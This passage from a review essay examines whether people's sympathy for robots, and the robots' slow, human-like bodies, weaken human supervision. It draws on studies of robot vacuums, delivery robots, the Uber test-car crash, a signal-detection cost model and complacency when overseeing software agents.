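Like the obedience experiments, these comparisons with humans can't settle whether a body makes people more lenient. Zhou and colleagues did find one difference between physical and virtual machines. People rated physical machines 0.67 standard deviations less competent than humans, and virtual ones 0.23 less. If a body made people overestimate a machine's ability, we would expect the gap to be smaller for physical machines. However, the two figures come from different sets of studies, so different tasks or settings could explain the result.

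### What hesitation measures

Researchers disagree about what counts as a feeling towards a robot, which makes these results hard to combine. In November 2026, the Russian news agency Архангельск-ИНФО (Arkhangelsk-INFO) reported on a review in *BMC Psychology*, for which researchers at the University of Milano-Bicocca examined 132 papers. They found that "emotion" could mean a feeling people attribute to the robot, an expression the robot displays, or the person's own response. Many papers gave no clear definition.

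"Anthropomorphism" was similarly ambiguous. Some papers used it to mean a robot's human-like design, and others used it to mean the belief that a machine has feelings. *A Literature Review on Anthropomorphism of Robots*, which covers 431 studies, also finds that the research is fragmented and often fails to distinguish between concepts.

According to the report on the Milano-Bicocca review, a robot's appearance didn't always produce positive emotions, but a person's tendency to humanise things reliably predicted their emotional reaction. *Feeling with a robot* (2023) likewise argues that human-like design can trigger empathy, but that its effect depends on this individual tendency. Two supervisors could therefore respond differently to the same cleaning robot, and making it look more mechanical might not help one who already humanises machines.

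The Milano-Bicocca researchers also found that most papers relied on questionnaires and few studied behaviour. Switch-off experiments add evidence about behaviour, but the time someone takes to press the button is also hard to interpret. Oberlender and Erel note that researchers have used it to measure both how alive a robot seems and how much empathy people feel for it, but Horstmann and colleagues attribute the longest delays in their experiment to surprise. Their paper gives reasons only for the 14 people who left the robot on, so it can't show whether those who switched it off waited out of pity, curiosity or confusion.

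## What people do and say around robots outside the laboratory

In a laboratory, people meet a robot for a few minutes with a researcher nearby. Outside it, they live with robot vacuums for years and walk past delivery robots, and nobody tells them how to behave. Researchers can observe what people do in these settings but have to guess why. In interviews, people can explain their behavior, though they may not know their own reasons or may want to sound sensible. Surveys reach far more people, but most of them have to imagine the robot they are asked about.

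### Robot vacuums at home

In 2006, Forlizzi and DiSalvo published an early study of families who had received a Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum. Some families named the robot and described its personality, and they changed how they cleaned and arranged their homes.

In *My Roomba Is Rambo* (2007), Sung, Guo and colleagues looked for such attachments among people who had chosen to own a Roomba. They read 760 messages on an owners' forum and found expressions of closeness to the robot in 188. They then questioned 30 owners from the forum, 18 by telephone and 12 by email. Twenty-one had named their Roomba, 18 felt that it had intentions, feelings or a character of its own, and three listed it as a member of the family.

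Sung and colleagues deliberately chose enthusiasts who had already written about their strong ties to the robot, so these numbers don't describe ordinary owners. Thirteen of the 30 households also owned other robots. The interviews are more useful for showing how affection and supervision can go together.

Several owners said they worried about their cleaning robot when it was in danger, or felt sorry for it when it was stuck. This made them watch it more closely. They followed it around, rescued it from under chairs and treated all this as entertainment. But someone watching for a trapped robot may not notice that it has cleaned badly.

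Twenty-seven of the 30 households had also changed their homes to suit the robot, usually by lifting cables or moving furniture. One owner threw away a shaggy rug, and another replaced a refrigerator that was too low for the robot to get under. When Sung and colleagues asked whether picking things up off the floor was a burden, people called it a token of appreciation for the robot's hard work, and some said it was the least they could do.

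The way owners tidy up for their cleaning robots is the clearest sign outside the laboratory that people respond to such a robot's apparent effort. It resembles the extra patience people showed the robot iCub after it seemed to work hard on a puzzle. But a tidy floor also helps the robot clean and keeps small objects from jamming it, so owners would have had a reason to tidy up even if they felt nothing for it.

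The owners' affection for the robot doesn't seem to have made them think it was more reliable than it was. They expected it to fail sometimes, and most of them cleaned its brushes and sensors nearly every time they used it. One man put dust in front of a new Roomba to see whether it vacuumed. By the definitions used here, these owners had a good deal of sympathy for the robot and fairly well-calibrated trust in it.

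In the interviews, some people said that bumping into the same wall or always missing a certain spot was part of their Roomba's personality. An owner of several robots called one crazy and another refined, but acknowledged that they probably ran much the same software. A supervisor who thinks of a missed corner as a quirk may stop treating it as a fault that somebody should fix. One woman kept buying replacements for early models that soon broke down, although she may have preferred an unreliable robot to vacuuming by hand.

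Another owner said he felt closer to his Roomba than to his Scooba, a mopping robot from the same manufacturer, because the Scooba worked in the kitchen and bathroom, where he spent less time. This fits the idea that physical presence matters, but it is one man's explanation of his own feelings.

### Cleaning robots in public places

People who pass a cleaning robot in a station haven't bought it and may never see it again. Babel, Kraus and Baumann studied how passengers coexisted with a large commercial cleaning robot at a train station. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in transit spaces, reports that the interactions Babel and colleagues recorded included people noticing the robot and moving out of its way. It also cites an experiment in which the size and movement of a large sweeping robot and a smaller cleaning robot affected how people walked around them.

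People would also step aside for a floor polisher with a human driver or a suitcase rolling toward them, so making way for a robot does not necessarily show deference. The effect of size suggests that at least some people were avoiding a collision. To detect deference, an observer would need a case in which the person moved even though the robot could easily have gone around them.

Curiosity is another common reaction. *Walking with Robots* mentions early observations of children who interfered with a robot's movement once they discovered they could play with its sensors. Children who do this may like the robot and still stop it from working.

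Some studies in public places also involve less autonomy than passers-by assume. Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024), in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*, describe sending two robotic rubbish bins around plazas in Manhattan and Brooklyn while hidden people steered them. This is a reasonable way to record first reactions to a machine that seems autonomous. But a human driver can respond to a wave or a joke, so the bins may have seemed more socially skilled than an autonomous robot would. The fieldwork included 20 hours with the robots over two summers, and Bu and colleagues note that few long-term studies of this kind exist.

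### Driverless cars that keep to the rules

A driverless car that keeps to the speed limit follows a rule that human drivers know well and often break. Other drivers might find the car considerate or resent being stuck behind it. A passenger might like the caution but dislike the longer journey.

Some of the best evidence about how other road users treat self-driving cars comes from videos. *The Halting Problem* (Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen, 2023) analysed recordings of Waymo and Tesla cars in traffic. The cars sometimes failed to give way, and sometimes failed to go when another road user had given way to them. In the second case, people were treating the cars with ordinary courtesy, though not necessarily out of sympathy, because drivers also let each other through to avoid crashes.

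People may take advantage of cars that drive cautiously. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Millard-Ball used game theory to argue that pedestrians will be able to step in front of driverless cars with impunity because the cars will avoid risks. A pedestrian who does this defers to the car less than to a human driver but relies on it more, because they are trusting it to stop. If the car fails to detect them, they have overtrusted it.

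People have also attacked driverless cars. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly is suddenly teeming with robots. Is resistance futile?* (2026) mentions several Waymo cars that people vandalised in San Francisco, sometimes with passengers inside, and five that burned during a protest in Los Angeles in 2025. These incidents show that driving courteously doesn't protect a car from attack, but they are little evidence of what people think of its speed, because a protester may be angry at the company or may have picked the car only as a large object to burn.

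### Delivery robots in Philadelphia

Delivery robots share the pavement with people on foot, so their speed is easier for others to judge. Robots made by Avride began carrying Uber Eats orders in Philadelphia on 10 March 2026. Cuffe (2026) reports in *Philly delivery robots expand to Grubhub and Wonder* that they are just under three feet tall, have animated eyes and a small flag, and can't climb stairs or enter buildings. Their top speed is 5 miles per hour, which is well above a normal walking pace and slightly faster than the fast walkers in the timescale-bias films, though they presumably go much slower in a lunchtime crowd.

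Within three weeks, videos showed people sitting on the robots, covering one with graffiti and kicking one over. Yet Chebanenko (2026) reports in *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia* that the pair who toppled a robot outside a parking garage eventually set it back on its wheels. They may have felt sorry for it, or they may have had their fun and wanted to avoid trouble.

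Reactions to a single robot can differ just as much. The Philadelphia Inquirer followed one for an hour in May. A man patted it and told it he loved it, and a woman muttered that it was creepy. A large group of schoolchildren then surrounded it, shouting "clanker", a *Star Wars* term that has become an insult for robots and AI. A passer-by eventually shooed them away and cleared a path. The newspaper also mentions reports of residents helping stuck robots.

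People are more often indifferent to robots than kind or abusive. In *Why a pink potato-like robot is wheeling around Philadelphia* (Byrne, 2026), Philip Dames, a robotics researcher at Temple University, says that most people barely gave the robots a second glance. People rarely film someone walking past a robot, so online videos make strong reactions look more typical than they are.

Cuffe cites a state estimate of eight robots in the city before June and a company figure of ten trips per robot per day. At that rate, the robots would have made about 1,700 trips in their first three weeks, compared with a handful of widely reported attacks. Many incidents probably went unreported, but the typical trip must have been uneventful.

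The robots' caution also makes them easy to obstruct. In a statement quoted in Fox News' *Food delivery robot rolls on through icy streets in Dallas*, the company said the robots usually stop and wait when someone interferes, and most people lose interest within a minute or so. This closely resembles Millard-Ball's prediction for cars, except that a robot of this size poses little danger to the person blocking it.

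### Why people block, kick or defend them

On 14 October, police arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired University of Pennsylvania professor, for disorderly conduct (Sottile, 2026, *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*). Officers had asked her to let a delivery robot pass and finish its delivery, and she repeatedly refused. She had been standing in front of the robots for months to protest against companies that replace human couriers to increase their profits, according to PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026).

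The woman who blocked the robot gave a stated reason that concerned delivery workers, though someone who only saw her do it might have concluded that she disliked robots or was impatient with slow ones. The robot's body matters mainly because it gives her something to stand in front of. It would be hard to protest in the same way against software that replaced office staff.

People can also defend the robots for reasons unrelated to sympathy. In viral videos in September, people called a woman who blocked a robot a "robophobe", and several commenters were shocked that anyone would delay life-saving medicine. Dooling (2026) points out in *No, Uber robots are not delivering medicine* that the robots carry none. These commenters were probably worried about an imaginary patient waiting for the delivery.

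In experiments for a doctoral dissertation, Lindsay Ouellette, a psychologist at Temple University, compared two motives for violence against robots (Billy Penn, 2026). The moral motive was that the robot seemed to deserve a kick because it malfunctioned or got in the way, and the practical one was a $100 reward. The reward had more influence. Giving the robot human-like features made no real difference to how willing people were to harm it. Donald Hantula, Ouellette's adviser, recommends letting delivery robots be "rectangles on wheels".

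*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), which analysed people's comments on videos of robot abuse, found instead that participants expressed more empathy the more lifelike the robot was. They tended to discuss the technical abilities of a six-legged "spider" robot, but often compared a four-legged, animal-like robot to a defenceless animal or a child.

The two results may be compatible, because viewers give up nothing by watching someone else attack a robot, while Ouellette's participants could lose $100 by sparing one. The viewers' comparisons also suggest that looking vulnerable may matter as much as looking human, and even a robot without a face could look vulnerable, such as a cleaning robot caught on a cable.

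Familiarity may matter too. Brookings' *How humans respond to robots* describes a study in which people did team-building exercises with six robotic dinosaurs and then refused to destroy them with a hammer. They agreed to break one only after the researchers threatened to destroy all six if they didn't. Pedestrians usually have no such history with the delivery robots they meet.

Poor performance can also make people hostile to robots. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a delivery robot ran over a woman's foot and scratched her leg while she waited at a junction. She said she wasn't against new technology in general but wanted people to introduce it more carefully. Her reaction fits the performance account of trust much better than it fits a reflexive dislike of machines.

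### Bomb-disposal crews

Bomb-disposal operators know their robots far better than pedestrians do, and their decisions have serious consequences. For her 2013 doctoral thesis, *The Quiet Professional*, Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military operators about the robots they used to inspect and disarm explosives. Many had named their robots, often after a celebrity or a partner, and some had painted the name on the side.

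When an explosion destroyed a robot, operators said they were angry at losing an important and expensive tool. Some also felt sad, and spoke of the "poor little guy" or of holding a funeral. But they told Carpenter that the prospect of losing the robot didn't affect whether they sent it into danger.

The operators said that sympathy for the robots did not change their decisions. They had good reason not to let it, because the alternative to risking the robot was often to risk a person. But they also had reason to say this even if it was untrue, since a soldier who admitted to sparing a robot would sound unprofessional. Interviews also can't reveal a hesitation of a few seconds that the operator never noticed. Mission records might, if they showed that crews took longer to send in a named robot than an identical unnamed one.

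Brookings tells a story in which the attachment did affect a practical choice. Soldiers sent the manufacturer a box of shrapnel that had once been their robot and asked for a repair. When the company offered a new robot, they said they wanted the old one. Brookings gives no date or unit for the story, and preferring a particular robot back at base is different from protecting it during a mission.

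These robots are also a poor test of how people supervise autonomous machines, because operators steer them by remote control. Some of Carpenter's interviewees saw the robot as an extension of themselves and felt that its technical limits reflected badly on them. Someone who supervises an autonomous cleaning robot might feel less responsible for its mistakes and find them easier to report.

### What surveys add

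Surveys suggest that whether people accept a robot depends heavily on the job. Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories, not hospitals or schools* (2026) reports that 68% of adults would prefer a robot for heavy lifting, but only 12% would choose one for caregiving. Evertiq's *Hexagon* (2026) reports that the poll covered 9,000 adults and 9,000 children in nine countries, and that 63% of the adults were comfortable with robots in factories and warehouses. Hexagon makes a humanoid robot for industry, so it benefits from a finding that people want robots in factories.

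Reluctance to let machines provide care may have little to do with their bodies. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted in June. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI being involved in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. The questions were about AI in general, most of which has no body. The two polls used different questions and sampled different populations, so their percentages aren't comparable, but both suggest that people are wary of handing this kind of work to any machine.

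Even within care, people may want different things from a machine depending on the task. Brookings describes an experiment in which participants chose a face for an assistive robot. For bathing and other grooming, most wanted something that behaved purely as equipment. For help with investing money, the most machine-like face was the least popular. People who want a bathing robot to look like equipment may want privacy rather than distrust the robot.

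None of these answers measures moral concern, meaning how wrong people think it would be to harm the machine. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) studied this in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, using a conjoint experiment. The 1,163 participants read descriptions of AIs that combined 11 features at random and judged how wrong it would be to harm each AI. Randomizing the features let the researchers estimate the effect of each one separately.

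All 11 features increased moral concern. A human-like physical body had one of the largest effects, along with features that made the AI seem kind or socially aware, such as cooperating and recognising emotions. Because the features varied independently, this is better evidence that a body matters than anecdotes about people's attachment to robot vacuum cleaners. However, the body was only described in writing, and it was human-like, unlike a cleaning robot's. People can also say it would be wrong to harm a machine and still stop it from finishing a job badly.

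*Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) used videos to change people's beliefs about robots' minds. Those who saw a video suggesting that robots could be conscious expected to feel more comfortable in shops and restaurants with robot staff than those who saw one suggesting they couldn't. Half of the first group chose to donate to a pro-robot organisation, compared with 40% of the second, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

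### Slowness, novelty, cuteness and usefulness

Most of this evidence makes it hard to tell whether shared constraints cause any of these reactions, because the constraints never vary independently of the robots' other features. A Philadelphia delivery robot moves at a pedestrian's pace, but it is also new to the city, has cartoonish eyes and carries someone's meal. A passer-by who frees it from a kerb could be responding to any of these. Ouellette's results count against the idea that human-like features protect a robot from violence, but they don't show whether such features encourage people to help.

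A few studies outside the laboratory included a comparison. Forlizzi gave six families either a Roomba or a light upright vacuum. According to Experientia's summary, *Ethnographic study of robotic products in the home*, families with the robot cleaned more often, more members of the household took part, and people spoke of the robot in social terms. The upright vacuum changed little. Both machines had bodies and did the same job, so neither a body nor usefulness can fully explain the difference. But the robot also moved by itself, was more novel and took longer to do the job, and six families are too few to show which of these mattered.

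Brookings describes a larger contrast from a 2008 study by Cory Kidd, in which people tracked their diet and exercise with pen and paper, a touchscreen, or a touchscreen attached to a small robot that spoke and made eye contact. Everyone using paper gave up within six weeks. The touchscreen group lasted the full six weeks, but only a few accepted an offer to continue for two more. Almost everyone with a robot accepted, and one person avoided the researcher's calls so they could keep the robot. The robot clearly kept people engaged, but it had a voice, eyes and friendly messages as well as a body, so the result can't be attributed to the body alone. The study also didn't test human-like limits, because the robot wasn't slow or visibly working hard.

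Studying owners over time could help rule out novelty as the reason they tidy up for a robot. In *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter gave Roombas to 30 households and made 149 home visits over six months, because researchers knew little about what happens once the novelty wears off. If owners still tidy up for a robot after years of living with it, novelty is unlikely to be the reason, though habit might be.

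Delivery companies could run a cleaner test with the robots they already have. They could cap some robots at 2 miles per hour and others at 4, keep everything else the same, and count how often people help, block or kick the robots in each group per mile travelled. Researchers could also test the effect of speed in a conjoint survey by adding "works at walking pace" or "takes an hour to clean a room" to the list of features. The survey would be cheaper, but only the test with real robots would show what people do when they are in a hurry.

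## Whether these reactions weaken human supervision

People can be fond of a robot without misjudging it, as the Roomba owners and bomb-disposal operators suggest. Affection weakens supervision only if it leads people to notice fewer faults or to tolerate more of the faults they do notice.

### Not looking and not acting

Suppose a hose comes loose on a robot mopping a kitchen. One supervisor is looking at their phone and never sees the puddle. Another sees it, thinks the robot is probably rinsing the floor, and lets it finish. The kitchen floods in both cases, but sympathy for the robot could explain only the second supervisor's failure to step in, because the first didn't know anything was wrong.

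Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, treats these as different failures. The supervisor with the phone has low sensitivity, meaning they are poor at telling faulty runs from normal ones, while the supervisor who waits has a high threshold for intervening. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to people who monitor AI systems and lists things that can stop them from detecting a problem, including a badly designed interface, too little time, and a lack of attention, motivation or training.

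People who feel sorry for a robot should still notice its faults as easily, but they may be more reluctant to stop it and need a stronger reason to do so, as the delays in the switch-off experiments suggest.

Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, explain how to find the best threshold. It depends on how often faults occur, how much each kind of mistake costs, and how alike faulty and normal runs look. If correct decisions cost nothing, their equation reduces to this:

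Average cost per run = (fault rate × share of faults missed × cost of a miss) + (rate of normal runs × share of them stopped × cost of a needless stop)

In a hypothetical example, a robot develops a fault on 5% of its runs. A missed fault does 50 units of harm and a needless stop does 1. On each run, the supervisor notices some evidence of trouble, such as an odd noise or a wet patch. The strength of this evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for normal runs and 1.5 for faulty ones. The supervisor's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two centres, here 1.5.

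1. Let p be the chance of a fault, given what the supervisor can see. Carrying on costs 50p on average, and stopping costs 1 − p. Stopping is cheaper once p exceeds 1/51, or about 2%, so this is the best intervention threshold.
2. Before the supervisor looks, the odds of a fault are 1 to 19. At the threshold, they are 1 to 50. The supervisor should therefore stop the robot whenever the evidence is at least 19/50 = 0.38 times as likely on a faulty run as on a normal one.
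3. Evidence of strength x is e^(1.5x − 1.125) times as likely on a faulty run. Setting this equal to 0.38 gives x = (1.125 + ln 0.38) / 1.5, or about 0.105.
4. About 8% of faulty runs fall below this point, so the supervisor misses them. About 46% of normal runs fall above it, so the supervisor stops them needlessly.

Suppose the supervisor dislikes interrupting the robot so much that a needless stop feels like a loss of 5. Stopping then seems worthwhile only when the chance of a fault exceeds 5/55, or about 9%. The ratio in step 2 rises from 0.38 to 1.9, and the cut-off in step 3 rises to about 1.18. The supervisor now misses about 37% of faults and needlessly stops about 12% of normal runs.

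The table compares these two supervisors with one who uses the best threshold but looks away for a third of the runs. It covers 1,000 runs, 50 of them faulty, and counts each needless stop at its actual loss of 1.

| Supervisor | Faults missed | Needless stops | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 4 | 435 | about 640 |
| Reluctant to interrupt | 19 | 113 | about 1,050 |
| Looks away for a third of the runs | 19 | 290 | about 1,260 |

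The reluctant supervisor and the one who looks away miss the same number of faults, but a manager could tell them apart by also counting needless stops. *Beyond detection rate* similarly recommends analysing false alarms as well as hits when studying the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's performance during a long watch.

A high threshold is a mistake only if stopping feels worse than it really is. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, a position paper, that a robot carrying a full container still has to put it down safely after someone cancels the task. If the average loss from stopping a robot with a tray of hot drinks really is 5, the reluctant supervisor has the right threshold.

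People can also set a poor threshold when they feel no sympathy for the machine. Lynn and colleagues cite several experiments in which people didn't easily adjust their thresholds to the rewards and penalties on offer. A supervisor who followed the calculation would stop nearly half of all normal runs, and many would abandon it to get the kitchen cleaned.

### Checking circuit boards after a robot

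One of the closest tests of supervision concerns social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. About half worked alone. The rest checked boards that an industrial robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected first, with red marks where it had found defects. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session, but Panda missed five defects in the last quarter.

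People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while people working after the robot found 3.3. The images were blurred except for a small square that people moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where they looked. Yet both groups uncovered about the same area and spent about the same time on each board. They gave similar ratings of their own effort and responsibility.

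Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who inspected boards after the robot looked at them without fully taking in what they saw, which would be a loss of sensitivity to defects. But a higher threshold for marking defects could also explain the result. Someone who noticed a faint scratch might have assumed that the robot would have marked it if it mattered. The study's main measures didn't include how often people marked sound components by mistake, so they can't separate the two explanations.

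The evidence for any difference is also modest. The reported p value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-tailed test, and the published test statistic would give about 0.07 in a two-tailed test. The groups also had different amounts of practice at finding defects. People working alone had been finding them from the start, whereas those working after Panda had seen 240 images with no defects left to find.

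Sympathy for the robot is an unlikely explanation. The students watched Panda work only briefly before they began, and a partition then hid it from view. Panda also had no obvious human-like limit, since it finished scanning in 30 minutes while the students took about 90. They may have paid less attention because the robot had been right so often.

People also pay less attention when they work with a reliable partner that isn't a robot. Cymek and colleagues describe earlier research in which people checked the quality of chemical products after another person had already checked it. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who checked alone. In another experiment, people using an automated assistance system looked at the information that revealed an error but didn't notice the error.

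A less reliable partner may not make people loaf. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier studies found no loafing when the partner was only moderately reliable, and that a poor partner can make people try harder.

Cymek and colleagues used a robot because they expected any loafing with machines to be strongest when the machine had a body. They had no comparison group that received the same marks from a computer program to test this, and they recommend that future studies examine AI without a body.

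### A car called Iris

Waytz, Heafner and Epley, in *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), tested whether human-like features make people trust a self-driving car more. They put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, and another had a car that could control its own steering and speed. A third group had the same self-driving car, but with a name, Iris, and a female voice. The voice gave the same information that the experimenter read aloud to the group with the nameless car. On the second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car in a crash that was almost impossible to avoid.

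Iris scored about half a standard deviation higher than the nameless self-driving car on a trust measure that combined questionnaire answers with people's reactions to the crash. The questionnaire answers alone didn't differ significantly between the two cars (p = 0.14). The clearest difference was that people in Iris stayed calmer, judging by heart rate and how startled they looked on video. Waytz and colleagues treat this calm as a sign of trust, but a friendly voice might soothe people whether or not they trust the car.

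The experiment offers little evidence about supervision. People in both self-driving cars looked away less than 3% of the time, so it could hardly show whether a name and a voice make people less attentive. The crash was also almost unavoidable, so people's willingness to take over could make little difference.

People blamed Iris and its makers less for the crash than they blamed the nameless car and its makers. A supervisor who excuses a machine may be slow to report its faults. But the other driver had clearly caused this crash, so blaming Iris less was reasonable.

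Waytz and colleagues attribute their results to perceived competence rather than pity. They argue that people expect a car to drive better if it seems able to think and sense its surroundings, and participants did rate Iris, the car with human-like features, as smarter and more aware. Both self-driving cars had the same simulated body and abilities, so the study tests the effect of human-like features, not the effect of a body or its limits.

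### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the driver had been streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system.

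The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The safety driver looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again with about 1 second left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to react. The safety driver began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

The safety driver failed to look, so there was no time for sympathy to make her more reluctant to take over. About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken control within 3 seconds of the driving system warning that it was disengaging, which showed that she would take over when prompted.

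The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system too little, usually because it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's test fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. In the previous 18 months, the fleet's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, but had hit something in only two. In one of those, the operator had taken over and swerved into a parked car.

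The NTSB also blamed Uber for failing to manage this risk. Uber filmed its safety drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company also began sending out one person per car instead of two. The safety driver's attention was even more important because the driving system was designed not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash, not prevent it.

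The NTSB's explanation does not depend on the car having a body, the driver being inside it, or the car travelling at ordinary road speeds, though these features may have encouraged her to relax. The agency cites similar complacency in air traffic control and simulated industrial monitoring, as well as the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*.

### The same lapses with software

Recent studies of people who supervise software agents provide a useful comparison, because these agents have no body. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote code. The code was correct on two tasks. On two others, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. On the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which passed the check. The researchers had warned participants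 that the check covered only basic functions.

People readily found the visible defects but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones for which the researchers had results. In 79% of the tasks where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it.

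A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. People caught half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. That comparison involves few people and different tasks, and overall they caught about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure as after one. Still, the pattern resembles the behavior of the Uber driver, who responded quickly to a warning and then looked at her phone for long spells.

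The researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom described becoming complacent in this way. One said they checked the system's work at first but became "mindless" once it was doing a good job. Others said they noticed the lapse only when something went wrong.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies design software agents makes such lapses more likely. Agents repeatedly ask for permission to act, and users eventually approve the requests without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. They also draw on Bainbridge's 1983 argument about the "ironies of automation", that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Their position paper bases its case on earlier research and doesn't test it in a new experiment.

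*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers start overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the job, and continue as they verify the results. But Mitchell and colleagues describe a study of experienced developers who used risky shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

These studies show that people can be complacent even when the machine has no body, but they can't rule out an effect of having one, because nobody in them supervised a robot. Complacency explains the circuit-board result and the Uber crash at least as well as sympathy does. It also explains the missed software defects, which sympathy for a struggling body can't.

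### When leniency is reasonable

Mitchell and colleagues note that software agents produce plans, actions and text faster than their users can properly review them. A slow robot's work is easier to follow, so people may be right to trust it somewhat more.

In the earlier example, suppose the supervisor looks at each run four times and each look provides independent evidence. Their sensitivity then doubles, from 1.5 to 3. With the original costs, the best supervisor would miss about 3% of faults and needlessly stop about 12% of normal runs.

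The reluctant supervisor also stopped about 12% of normal runs but missed 37% of faults. Someone who rarely interrupts a robot may therefore be too lenient, or may have watched it well enough to know when to leave it alone. In practice, four looks at the same robot would provide much of the same information, so the gain from the extra looks would be smaller.

Slowness can also reduce the harm from a missed fault. A supervisor who overlooks a leak in the first minute may notice it in the fifth, when the damage is still limited to one corner of the kitchen. If this reduced the average harm from a missed fault from 50 to 10, the best threshold would rise from about 2% to about 9%. The supervisor who disliked interrupting the robot used this same threshold, so that behaviour would now be correct.

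A body can also make faults easier to notice. A robot stuck under a table is more obvious than an error in a program's code. But many physical faults stay hidden. For example, a robot can wipe a kitchen counter with a dirty cloth and leave it looking clean.

The extra time helps only if the supervisor uses it. Human-like speeds can also leave little time to intervene. The Uber car was travelling at 45 miles per hour, a normal speed for a human driver, which left only a few seconds to prevent the crash.

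Software agents can also be easy to interrupt. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that let people take control when necessary. Part of a slow robot's advantage may therefore come from the chance to step in at the right moment, which designers can also build into software.

### A slow body with fast software

A limit on a robot's body doesn't limit the software that controls it. The software may generate and discard many plans while the robot rolls a few centimetres. This weakens the case for trusting a slow robot, which depends on the supervisor being able to learn what they need by watching it move.

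In the last few seconds before the Uber crash, for example, the car's software repeatedly switched between classifying the woman with the bicycle as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Each time, it treated her as a new object and ignored where she had been, so it never correctly predicted her path. Someone watching the car would have seen little sign of the problem until it was almost too late.

The gap between movement and understanding may matter more as robots become more versatile. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe the rise of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and verbal instructions into movements. They warn that such a model can misidentify an object and then produce a plausible but unsafe plan. They add that a humanoid robot might not predict that a full glass of milk will slide off a tilted table.

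In the timescale-bias experiments, people saw more of a mind in things that moved at human speed. If the same is true of robots, a supervisor may assume that a robot that moves like a careful waiter also has a waiter's common sense. No study has tested this directly, but a body's limits could plausibly mislead people about the software in this way.

Even smooth, careful movement can be dangerous if the robot has misunderstood the scene. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm could keep well clear of the pitcher and still drag it off the table. They also describe a system that worked out safety rules for a four-legged robot from camera images. In 30 physical trials, the system's remaining failures came from misreading the situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place, and none came from crossing a correct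 boundary.

A software update can also make a supervisor's experience out of date overnight, while a human colleague rarely changes that quickly. After the crash, Uber changed its driving software to predict that a pedestrian might cross the road outside a crosswalk, and to keep a record of an object's past positions after reclassifying it. These changes improved the software, but the cars looked much the same. A safety driver with 73 trips on the old software would have known less about how the new version behaved.

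Supervisors may also trust a fleet too much when all its machines share a flaw. Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe, and if they all ran the same software, none of them could have predicted that a pedestrian would jaywalk. A supervisor who saw 39 of them drive safely might still have felt confident about the fortieth. Tired human drivers make mistakes too, but they don't usually all misjudge the same pedestrian in the same way.

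Supervising a fleet also takes away the extra time a person has to watch a slow robot. If one person supervises 20 cleaning robots, and each takes an hour to clean a room, the supervisor has an average of three minutes to watch each one. Most of each robot's work therefore happens while the supervisor is watching another robot.

Researchers have only begun to study how people supervise robots that run on language models. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?*, reviewed 86 studies of such robots and found that the research was largely exploratory, with widely varying methods and measures. They list maintaining an appropriate level of trust as one challenge for future work.

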